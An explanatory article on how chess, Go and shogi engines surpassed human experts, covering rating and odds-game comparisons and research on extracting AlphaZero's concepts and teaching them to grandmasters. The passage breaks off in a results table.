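# Superhuman game-playing AI and the human experts it outperforms

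## How did machines overtake the best human players, and how large is the gap?

Chess, Go and shogi (the Japanese relative of chess) are two-player board games with no hidden information and no luck. Computer programs now play all three better than any person. A program that plays such a game or evaluates its positions is called an engine, and an engine is superhuman if it would beat the best human player in a match. Chess engines became superhuman sometime between 1997 and 2006, and Go and shogi engines had done so by 2017. Most of the strongest engines are free, including Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go. They run on home computers, and professionals use them to prepare for games.

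### How an engine chooses a move

Nearly every engine combines a search with an evaluation. The search works through possible continuations from the current position, and the evaluation scores the positions it reaches by which side stands better. Scores are traditionally given in pawns, so +1 means White is ahead by about the worth of one pawn. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a paper that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1952. The evaluation is necessary because no search can reach the end of the game, so the program has to stop earlier and estimate who stands better. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) gives estimates of 10^40 legal chess positions and 10^120 possible games.

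A chess program using minimax assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning saves work without changing the result by skipping replies that can't affect the choice. For example, if White can play A or B, the program might search B first and find that Black's best reply leads to an equal position, scored 0.0. It then searches A and finds a reply that leaves White at −3, equivalent to being a knight down. Black would pick that reply or a better one, so A is worth −3 at most, and the program can drop A without looking at Black's other replies.

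A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Without pruning, that is enough to cover every line about seven turns deep, counting each player's move as one turn. Alpha-beta pruning can nearly double that depth if the program tries the good moves first.

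People wrote chess engines' evaluation rules by hand until the late 2010s. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) describes how chess masters told programmers what pieces were worth and which pawn formations were good, and the programmers turned this into rules. But masters cannot put everything they know into words. Anicker, a sociologist who worked through 271 hours of tournament commentary, found a commentator at the 2024 world championship who called some weak squares ugly and admitted that he could not explain why, which gives a programmer little to turn into a rule. The early engines therefore combined a crude version of human chess knowledge with an enormous amount of calculation. They were excellent in chaotic positions and poor in quiet ones that called for a long plan.

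### From Deep Blue to the last even matches

Garry Kasparov had been world champion for 11 years when he first played Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996. The machine then calculated about 100 million moves a second, according to NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago*. It won the opening game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion under regular tournament conditions. Kasparov won three of the next five games and drew the other two, winning the match 4–2.

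IBM brought an upgraded Deep Blue to New York in May 1997, and this time it beat Kasparov 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position he could probably have drawn, and he suspected that a strong human had helped the machine. Anicker thinks the suspicion was at least reasonable, because human judgement would have supplied what engines of the time lacked.

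A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, and results over the next few years support that doubt. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. Kasparov drew two matches in 2003, 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with a version of Fritz. Machines then quickly pulled ahead. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, by 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the reigning champion, 4–2. Since then, no world champion has played a serious match against a top engine on even terms.

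Chess programs improved through better software as well as faster hardware. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Better evaluation and pruning compensated for the slower search.

### Go, and programs that teach themselves

These methods worked poorly in Go. The board has 19 by 19 lines, so a typical turn offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Worse, the stones are all identical and each one's value depends on the stones around it, so nobody could write a decent function for evaluating positions. In 2006, programmers made progress by replacing that function with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from a position, counts who wins, and spends more of its effort on the moves that have done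 well so far. This brought Go programs to strong amateur level, where, Plaat recounts, they stayed for years. Experts thought a win over the best professionals was at least a decade away.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo overtook the best human Go players using neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings a computer adjusts by training on examples. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in strong human games, then improved through self-play, learning from games against itself. In March 2016 in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the professionals watching. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

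AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented that December, dropped the human games. It started with the rules and random moves. For any position, its network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses both. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result the search has found after that move, P is the probability from the network, N is the number of visits to the position so far, n is the number of visits to that particular move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that look promising but that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up. So the search begins with the network's hunches and gradually replaces them with what it finds.

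The program trains by playing against itself, running a search of several hundred steps before each move. It then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the moves the search preferred and its estimate of the outcome is closer to how the game ended. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better examples for the next round of training.

AlphaZero reached Stockfish's level at chess after about four hours of self-play, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72. Chess programmers fairly objected that Stockfish had played without its opening book and with a rigid time limit. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under better conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined roughly a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish.

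Both kinds of program also overtook humans at shogi. Engines took longer to master shogi than chess because captured pieces change sides and can return to the board, so the board does not empty towards the end as it does in chess. Programs of the older type, whose builders tuned the evaluation on large collections of games, were beating professionals by 2013. In the spring of 2017 one of them, Ponanza, won both games against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. AlphaZero then beat Elmo, that year's computer shogi champion, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws. Computers have also beaten leading professionals at no-limit poker and reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II, though the very best StarCraft players could still win.

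DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Volunteers rebuilt it from the published description as Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final of the main engine championship in 2019. Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by borrowing an idea from shogi programmers, a neural network small enough to run millions of times a second on an ordinary processor. A move changes only a few squares, so the program can update most of the network's first layer from the previous position instead of recomputing it. Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search and began using the network to evaluate positions. It has won every final of that championship since, and in 2023 the developers deleted the last of the hand-written evaluation rules.

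The two lines have more or less merged. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network.

### The gap in rating points

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

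Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, and E is the share of the points the player should expect, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give an E of 0.5. A player rated 400 below the opponent should expect 1/11 of the points, or about nine in a hundred games.

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* compares the Elo ratings of human and machine chess players. Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in 2014, while the best engines are above 3600. An April 2025 list rated Stockfish at 3642, 760 points above Carlsen's peak. Since 10^(760/400) is about 79.4, Carlsen's expected share of the points is 1/80.4, or about 1.2 points in 100 games, which is equivalent to two or three draws and losses in all the rest.

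Updating the ratings to 2026 hardly changes the estimated gap, but using a different rating list does. CCRL, a volunteer group that runs engines against each other under fixed conditions, has Stockfish at about 3650 on its main list. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), the bulletin of a rival group, put Stockfish 18 at 3612. The news site Chessdom reported a list with Stockfish at 3707 and Leela at 3670. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes two lists for chess from shuffled starting positions, which rate Stockfish 18 at 3829 and 4093.

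| List | Stockfish | Lead over Carlsen's 2882 | Carlsen's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT, February 2026 | 3612 | 730 | 1.5 |
| CCRL main list, 2026 | 3650 | 768 | 1.2 |
| List reported by Chessdom | 3707 | 825 | 0.9 |
| CCRL, partly shuffled start (Chess324) | 3829 | 947 | 0.4 |
| CCRL, Freestyle chess (fully shuffled start), fast games | 4093 | 1211 | 0.1 |

The last two rows involve the same program version, but their numbers are 264 points apart. Taken literally, they would mean Carlsen scores four times as well on one list as on the other, which is absurd.

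Elo measures only differences within a group of players who meet each other. If every rating in the group rose by 300, all the predictions would stay the same. Human ratings are comparable with each other because humans play humans, and engine ratings because engines play engines, but hardly any games connect the two groups. A Swedish group that tests engines tied its list to games against people in 2000, and everything since then is extrapolation. The statistical method matters as well. A contributor to the forum thread *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* pointed out that the CCRL and CEGT lists had come to differ by 200 to 250 points for engines of good amateur strength, largely because the testers calculated ratings with different software. The person who started the thread did not claim to know which list was closer to the human scale.

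"About one point in a hundred" is therefore a fair reading of the formula, but it isn't a measurement. Anicker's claim that no elite player could hope to win a single game is probably safer.

### The gap in pieces

Odds games, in which the stronger player gives up something at the start, are an older way to compare unequal players. They have a great advantage over the rating lists because people actually play them against engines.

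Engines used to be mediocre at giving odds, which means starting the game with less material than the opponent. Stockfish could give small odds in 2014, when it started a pawn down in two games against Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-ranked player, and won 1½–½. But in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 at knight odds. (Grandmaster is the highest title in chess and usually goes with a rating of 2500 or more; international master is the next title down, at about 2400.) An ordinary engine's search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies. When the engine is a knight down, nearly every move looks lost against such an opponent, so it has little reason to prefer the moves that would give a human trouble.

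Members of the Leela community fixed this by training networks on games that begin with a piece missing and adjusting the search to allow for a fallible opponent. The resulting bots play on Lichess, a free chess site, and had played more than a million games by December 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reported the first big result. Later scores come from the project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, gave the Nakamura results in a forum post in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Blitz games last a few minutes a side, and bullet games are shorter.

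| Engine starts without | Time for each player | Human side | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15–3 |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44½–14½ |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players averaging 2166, no grandmasters | 22–9 |
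| Queen (human lacks a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 14–20 |
| Queen | 3 min | Jaan Ehlvest, grandmaster, aged 63 | 3–1 |
| Queen | Bullet | Hikaru Nakamura | Level |

To a chess player these scores are startling. A master who loses a rook for nothing normally resigns on the spot. Yet the rook-odds bot's results against top-50 grandmasters in blitz correspond to a rating of 2909, higher than Carlsen's peak. (The two numbers are for different speeds of play, so the comparison is loose.)

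Xiong's is the only winning score at queen-for-knight odds. Kaufman had offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at 3 min + 1 s, and apart from Xiong and one international master who scored 25–32, nobody came close to breaking even. Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, lost on his first day and had practised on the queen-odds bot. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, because it tended to keep the position closed so that the human, with the clock running, could not make progress without giving something back.

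The biggest qualification to these results is how much time the human has. The Jerusalem event gave the humans 90 minutes each and offered prize money, and they played at a chess club, which ruled out secret help from another engine. The bot moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. It still won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, but its performance rating was 2321, about 600 points below its blitz figure. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a fair handicap at these slow time limits is a rook against an international master rated about 2400, and a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. The knight estimate rests on very few slow games, including one that Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had helped IBM build Deep Blue, lost with an hour on his clock.

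The winners in Jerusalem had to play almost without error. By Lichess's accuracy score, which measures how closely a person's moves match the engine's preferred ones, nobody won with less than 97%, and some players lost with over 90%. An extra rook is more than enough to win with perfect play, so the odds games measure how often strong humans go wrong when an opponent keeps setting them problems. A bot trained to do that will bring out more errors than a general engine would. The figures also come from the project itself, mostly from informal online games. Even allowing generously for that, the size of the handicap shows the gap better than any rating. It is roughly a knight against a strong grandmaster with plenty of time, and more than a rook in blitz.

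### Superhuman is not perfect

None of these engines plays perfectly, and checkers shows the difference between matching the best humans and perfect play. Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, could match the best human players by the mid-1990s, but its creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and his colleagues did not solve the game until 2007. They computed the true result of all of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the starting position until the lines of play reached positions in that database. They found that checkers is a draw if both sides play correctly, and the program now has a strategy that cannot lose. This is called a weak solution because it covers play from the start of the game but not every position that could arise.

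Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, chess an estimated 10^40, and Go about 10^170. Complete databases for chess cover only positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. Researchers have solved Go only on very small boards, such as 5 × 5. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, but nobody has proved it.

Chess engines' games show that they still make mistakes. In a 2019 cup final, Stockfish lost to Leela from a seven-piece position that endgame databases list as a draw. Engine testers usually play games in pairs, with each program taking both sides of the same opening. A perfect player could never lose a pair, because it would do at least as well with each colour as its opponent did with that colour. The Stockfish developers report that version 19 wins more than three times as many pairs against version 18 as it loses. Since each version loses some pairs, both make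 errors, even though version 18 was already far stronger than any human.

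## What do the engines know that human experts did not?

An engine could beat every grandmaster just by calculating more, without knowing anything about the game that grandmasters don't. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) distinguish computing power from two other advantages, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge and knowledge that people lack. Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people, so AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is a better place to look for something new. But AlphaZero still searches far more than a grandmaster, who looks at dozens of positions, perhaps a few hundred, when choosing a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's paper introducing AlphaZero, reports that it searched 80,000 chess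 positions a second.

### Pawns, sacrifices and kings

The pawns on the left and right edges of the board are called rook's pawns. Players learn early not to move them in the opening, because doing so uses a turn that could bring out a piece and may weaken the king's shelter. Strong players did sometimes push the h-pawn (on the right edge, from White's side) up the board, usually as part of an all-out attack. AlphaZero also did it in quiet positions, and often kept going until the pawn stood right up against the pawns in front of the enemy king. There it guards a square next to the king, so the king can't escape to that square and a white queen that lands on it may give checkmate. Even if the attack fails, the pawn is two steps from becoming a queen, so Black has to keep something nearby to stop it.

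*Game Changer* (2019), a book about AlphaZero's games by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, devotes a chapter to this pawn march. Top players seem to have pushed the pawn more often afterwards, though the evidence is anecdotal, as *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) notes.

AlphaZero's willingness to give up material surprised people even more. Players count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The usual advice is to give points away only if you can see how to win them back or force checkmate. AlphaZero gave up pawns with no such return in sight. Kasparov (2018) observed in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that it put piece activity ahead of material. Sadler, quoted in TheArticle, said it might sacrifice a couple of pawns just to open a file (a column of squares) against the enemy king.

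Sacrificing material can work because the point values of pieces are averages. A bishop stuck behind its own pawns still counts as 3 points, but if it can't get out for 20 moves, the opponent is in effect playing with an extra piece. Human masters knew this, and some, including Kasparov, were famous for such sacrifices. AlphaZero's network doesn't need the fixed values, measured in pawns, that engines with hand-written rules had to assign to every open file and trapped bishop.

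Strong engines are much better than people at telling which attacks on the king will work. This affects how much shelter the king needs. The standard advice is to castle early, which puts the king behind a row of pawns near the corner, and then to leave those pawns alone, but this shelter only matters if the opponent has an attack that works. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the former world champion Kramnik looked at games between versions of AlphaZero saved at different points in its training, and he could see this skill develop. An early version overrated its own attacks and underrated its opponent's. A later one sometimes accepted material that its opponent sacrificed for an attack, defended accurately and won with the extra material.

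Some of this is calculation that no human could copy. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of Schut and colleagues' study, notes that AlphaZero can defend complicated positions that a human might hesitate to enter. Knowing that a king is safer than it looks helps only a player who can find the defence.

### An attack that AlphaZero called off

One position from Schut and colleagues' paper shows an engine's superior judgement and takes little chess knowledge to follow. White's queen and rooks are aimed at the right-hand side of the board, where Black's king has lost part of its shelter. A white rook can capture on the right edge and continue the attack. Most players would do that, because checkmate wins the game and Black's king looks close to it.

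AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to White's back row and starts moving its pieces to the left. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though it eases the pressure on the king, takes a long time and gives Black a chance to reorganise.

The general idea behind such a switch, which chess teachers have taught for generations, is that pieces gathered to defend one side of the board are badly placed to defend the other. With the enemy king apparently defenseless, most players would not realize that this is the moment to switch. Schut and colleagues come closest to naming the idea with "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but they warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

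### Move 37 and the corner invasion

Go players count lines from the edge of the board. Stones on the third line mostly claim territory along the edge, and stones on the fourth line mostly build strength towards the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it down towards the edge. Teachers said to play it only on the third or fourth line. A shoulder hit on the fifth line presses down a fourth-line stone, which lets the opponent take three rows of territory underneath instead of the usual two, and that seemed too much to give away.

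AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), AlphaGo project leader David Silver recalls that Go players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move gave up territory at the edge but combined with AlphaGo's other stones to build strength in the centre. Silver credits that pattern with winning the game, though one game is not enough evidence to establish this.

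AlphaGo estimated that one human in ten thousand would have thought of the move. The part of the program trained on human games gave it a very low probability, but the search selected it anyway. The estimate measures how unusual a move is, not how good it is. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* recounts that AlphaGo gave the same odds for another famous move of the match, this one by Lee. AlphaGo had not predicted that move, which Lee played in the fourth game, the only one he won.

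The early corner invasion probably matters more to ordinary play. Many games open with a stone on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade at the point where the two third lines cross, and live there. Players used to advise waiting, because the invader gets a small corner while the defender gets a wall of stones facing the centre, and the wall seemed more valuable on an almost empty board.

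Later versions of AlphaGo invaded within the first few moves of the game. They also left out a pair of textbook moves in which the invader crawls along the edge and the defender strengthens the wall. Without those moves, the wall keeps its weak points and the invader is free to play first elsewhere. A wall is useful only if there is something to attack near it, and a cautious opponent can stay away.

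Something similar happened in the corners, where players had refined standard sequences, called joseki, over many centuries. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero, a version that started from random play, rediscovered the human joseki during 40 days of training. It then dropped some of them for previously unknown sequences, which professionals now study.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

These descriptions all come from people watching games and reporting what struck them. McGrath and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and Google Brain that included Kramnik, examined AlphaZero's network itself to see whether human chess concepts could be read from its internal activity. AlphaZero had never trained on a human game, so it couldn't have learned those concepts by imitation.

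Their tool was a linear probe, and they used it as follows.

1. They defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. "White has both bishops" gives 1 or 0. Other concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, an older version of that engine. The team also wrote 116 concepts of its own.
2. They fed positions from human games into the network, which processes a position in 20 layers. After each layer they recorded its activations, a list of 16,384 numbers.
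3. They fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the concept:

   estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here each z is an activation, each w is a weight and b is a constant. The fitting procedure penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This keeps the probe too simple to compute the concept itself, so it can only detect a concept that the network already represents.
4. They tested the probe on 30,000 positions they had not used to fit it. For concepts with a range of values, the score was r², which is 1 if the probe is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average.
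5. They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved throughout a million steps of training.

The first control is a probe that reads the raw board, which shows how much of a concept is available before the network does any computation. The second is a probe trained to predict random numbers, which shows whether the method would find a "concept" in anything.

Many concepts passed. The probe could predict Stockfish 8's overall score with an r² above 0.75 from the middle of the trained network. It could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks ahead a little before the search begins. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for this, because its search plays out the captures first.

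McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation at different stages of training. Together with the probes and the opening moves, these predictions give a rough timetable of AlphaZero's learning.

| Training steps | What appears |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict AlphaZero's evaluation |
| 25,000–60,000 | Recognisable openings replace near-random first moves |
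| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to matter |
| 64,000 | Stockfish 8's overall score becomes readable with r² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | Piece values settle close to the textbook ones |

Kramnik described the same order without having seen these measurements. He thought the version trained for 16,000 steps lost to the one trained for 32,000 because it misjudged material, which is also where human beginners start, and that the later versions differed in king safety.

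A successful probe shows that a concept can be predicted from the network's activity, but something that merely correlates with the concept would produce the same result. It doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the obvious test is hard to run because changing one feature of a chess position, such as whether the queen can be captured, also changes several others. A failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is absent, since the network may store it in a form that a simple weighted sum can't read. The biggest limitation for this question is that somebody has to define a concept before the probe can look for it, so the method can find human knowledge in the network but not ideas that people didn't already have.

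### Openings compared with five centuries of human games

Comparing openings does not require a probe. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's choice of first move, at each stage of training, with human games going back to 1475. They measured the spread of choices by its entropy in bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular moves that would produce the same spread.

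Before 1800, human first moves had an entropy of 0.33 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely moves, because nearly everyone pushed the pawn in front of the king two squares. By the end of the 20th century, the entropy had risen to 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves. AlphaZero's choices narrowed instead, from all 20 legal first moves being equally likely (4.32 bits) to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, or roughly seven to eight moves, across three training runs. The directions of these changes are more reliable than the final numbers, because only 135 human games survive from before 1800 and AlphaZero's training deliberately adds random variation that keeps some probability on poor moves.

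Human players started with one good opening move and slowly came to trust others, while AlphaZero started with all possible moves and gave up the bad ones. They settled on much the same openings. The original AlphaZero paper reports that every opening with more than 100,000 games in an online database also appeared frequently in AlphaZero's self-play.

The most interesting case is the Berlin Defence, a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening. Theorists long thought it slightly worse for Black than the usual pawn move, until Kramnik used it to take Kasparov's title in 2000. In two of four training runs from different random starting points, AlphaZero came to prefer the Berlin soon after learning the basics, giving it about 90% of the probability. The other two runs gave nearly as much to the traditional pawn move. McGrath and colleagues don't find this split surprising, since the two replies are about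 equally good in theory. Human players took centuries to accept the Berlin, but they did so 17 years before AlphaZero, which needed only a small fraction of its training.

### Shared, human-only and machine-only knowledge

Schut and colleagues divide knowledge of a game into what humans and machines both know, what only humans know, and what only machines know. The probes searched for shared knowledge. Move 37 is Schut and colleagues' main example of machine-only knowledge, although it became shared knowledge soon after professionals studied it.

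Human experts also know some things that the engines do not, though this knowledge gets the least attention. The preprint notes that people play against people, so they may choose a move that is slightly worse against a perfect opponent because a person would find it harder to answer. AlphaZero played only against itself and had no reason to learn this. Ordinary engines lacked the same knowledge, which made them poor at giving knight odds (starting the game without one knight).

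Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero had knowledge that humans lack by comparing its games with grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. They ran positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied, called the rank. In two late layers, the rank was higher for AlphaZero's games. The raw positions from those games had a lower rank than the human ones, so the extra variety in the activations didn't come from the positions alone.

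This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A direction in a network isn't necessarily an idea, let alone a useful one. The network had trained on AlphaZero's games, so it might well draw finer distinctions in them than in anyone else's. Grandmasters' games also show only some of what they know. The queen retreat came from this search for machine-only concepts. Grandmasters who studied examples of the concepts went on to find more of AlphaZero's moves, which is better evidence that the concepts are real.

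### How much of it was new?

Kasparov is the best-known proponent of the view that AlphaZero changed what we know about chess. He wrote that it re-evaluated even basics such as the relative values of the pieces. He added that because the program had programmed itself, "its style reflects the truth", a line that Hassabis (2018), the head of DeepMind, shared with delight. Sadler and Regan make the same kind of claim in their title, and Sadler called AlphaZero's games superb.

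These are expert opinions about a selection of games. DeepMind initially published only ten games from the hundred-game match against Stockfish, all of them AlphaZero wins, although most of the match was drawn. Kasparov also admitted he was pleased that AlphaZero's dynamic style resembled his own, which suggests that a human already played this way. His claim about truth doesn't hold up, since training runs that differed only in their random starting points led to different preferred replies to the Ruy Lopez.

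The claim about piece values is half right. AlphaZero's average values ended up close to those in beginners' books. But as training went on, Stockfish 8's measure of material imbalance, which adjusts for the position, became harder to predict from the network's later layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero weighs such imbalances differently.

Kasparov also wrote that "Deep blue was the end, AlphaZero is a beginning". *Diversifying AI* (2023) quotes this and adds that almost all modern engines have since adopted neural networks for evaluation. That revolutionized how people build engines, but it doesn't show how much of human chess theory was wrong.

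Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) take the opposite view in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, using chess to argue that superhuman intelligence isn't omnipotence. They point out that AlphaZero rediscovered human openings, that experts can understand most of its moves, and that it lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. It found no secret way to win, and they think its biggest lessons for humans were to push the h-pawn a little more often and to be less afraid of giving up pawns to restrict the opponent.

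They are right about the openings and the general principles. The missing shortcut is much weaker evidence. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, there is no shortcut to a win for even a perfect player to find. They are also generous in counting a move as comprehensible if an expert can list reasons for and against it, even if the expert can't say why it is better than the alternative. Any master could list such reasons for the queen retreat, but most would still have captured with the rook. Their list of lessons includes only those that people managed to put into words, which probably leaves out a good deal.

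Later results have weakened one of their examples. They estimated that AlphaZero would play at a rating of only about 1500 if it started without its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. Leela's queen-odds bot has since been competitive with grandmasters in fast games. Unlike AlphaZero, the bot was trained for queen-odds games, and with more time a grandmaster should still win easily. But they counted a pawn as 200 rating points and a queen as ten times that, as if material were worth the same in every position and against every opponent.

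In chess, the evidence supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's view of which ideas are important. It also supports Kasparov and Sadler's view of how much better a player can be at judging which of those ideas matters in a given position. The case for a revolution is stronger in Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned the standard human corner sequences and then abandoned some of them.

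## Can an engine's knowledge be taught to people?

A player who asks an engine about a position gets an evaluation and a line of moves, but no reason. The queen retreat from the previous section, where AlphaZero calls off an attack that looks close to winning, shows the difficulty. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* prints part of AlphaZero's calculation for it: eight moves for White and seven for Black, two short side lines, and the verdict that White is better. Near the end, White lets Black take a bishop, then moves a knight, attacking a rook and uncovering an attack on the queen.

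A strong player can check that the line works. But Black can avoid it, and it doesn't show what was wrong with the natural rook capture. If the player asked the engine about that capture, she would get another line and a lower number. Neither would help her choose a move next week, when the pieces stand on slightly different squares. For that she needs a reason general enough to cover both positions, but specific enough to exclude the many positions in which she should keep attacking.

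### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero doesn't give reasons for its moves, so Schut and colleagues tried to teach with examples. They looked inside AlphaZero for something that several of its plans have in common, collected positions that share it, and gave these to grandmasters as puzzles. This method starts from AlphaZero's own choices, whereas the probes described earlier could only detect concepts that somebody had already defined.

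When AlphaZero searches a position, it builds a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the best line from the tree and a clearly worse one, ran the positions in both through the network, and recorded the activations in a late layer. They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the better line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the worse line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight in v and adding up the results, which gives each position a score. The better line must score higher than the worse one at every step by some margin, because without the margin a v made up entirely of zeros would qualify.

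Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 in the better line and 2, 3 and 4 in the worse one. A weight of 1 on the second activation and 0 on the others would score the better line higher, at 5 against 3. A real layer can have 16,384 activations, so a huge number of lists of weights would work. The method picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which sets most of the weights to zero, and the result is a candidate concept.

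A single pair of lines would leave a lot to chance, so the researchers added worse lines that branch off from the best one at later moves. They ignored pairs whose two lines AlphaZero evaluated almost equally, because the choice between them was more or less arbitrary. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers also wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they compared two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, and kept the positions from its games where the two networks ranked different moves highest.

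### Which concepts are worth teaching?

Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues discarded any they could not teach to another network. For each candidate, they collected more positions whose lines satisfied the same inequalities, then tried to teach it to an older version of AlphaZero. They used the latest version whose top move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of these positions, because it could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept.

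The researchers trained the pupil to imitate the finished network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Imitating a much stronger player might help whatever the positions, so they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The pupil trained on the concept improved more, even when tested on random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

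The researchers then checked whether each remaining concept was new to people. They extracted typical patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and tried to rebuild the concept's weights by combining patterns from one source or the other. The novelty score was

(error using human patterns) − (error using AlphaZero patterns)

A concept passed if this was positive no matter how many patterns they allowed, and 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed. So about 24 of every 1,000 candidates were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those were also new by this measure.

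The novelty check is less convincing than the teaching test because it has the same weaknesses as the rank comparison in the previous section. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept may pass even though it is closely related to a familiar one, such as a sacrifice for long-term gain, used in an unfamiliar setting.

### Four grandmasters solve AlphaZero's puzzles

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers chose at random which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after, and did not tell the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

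| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
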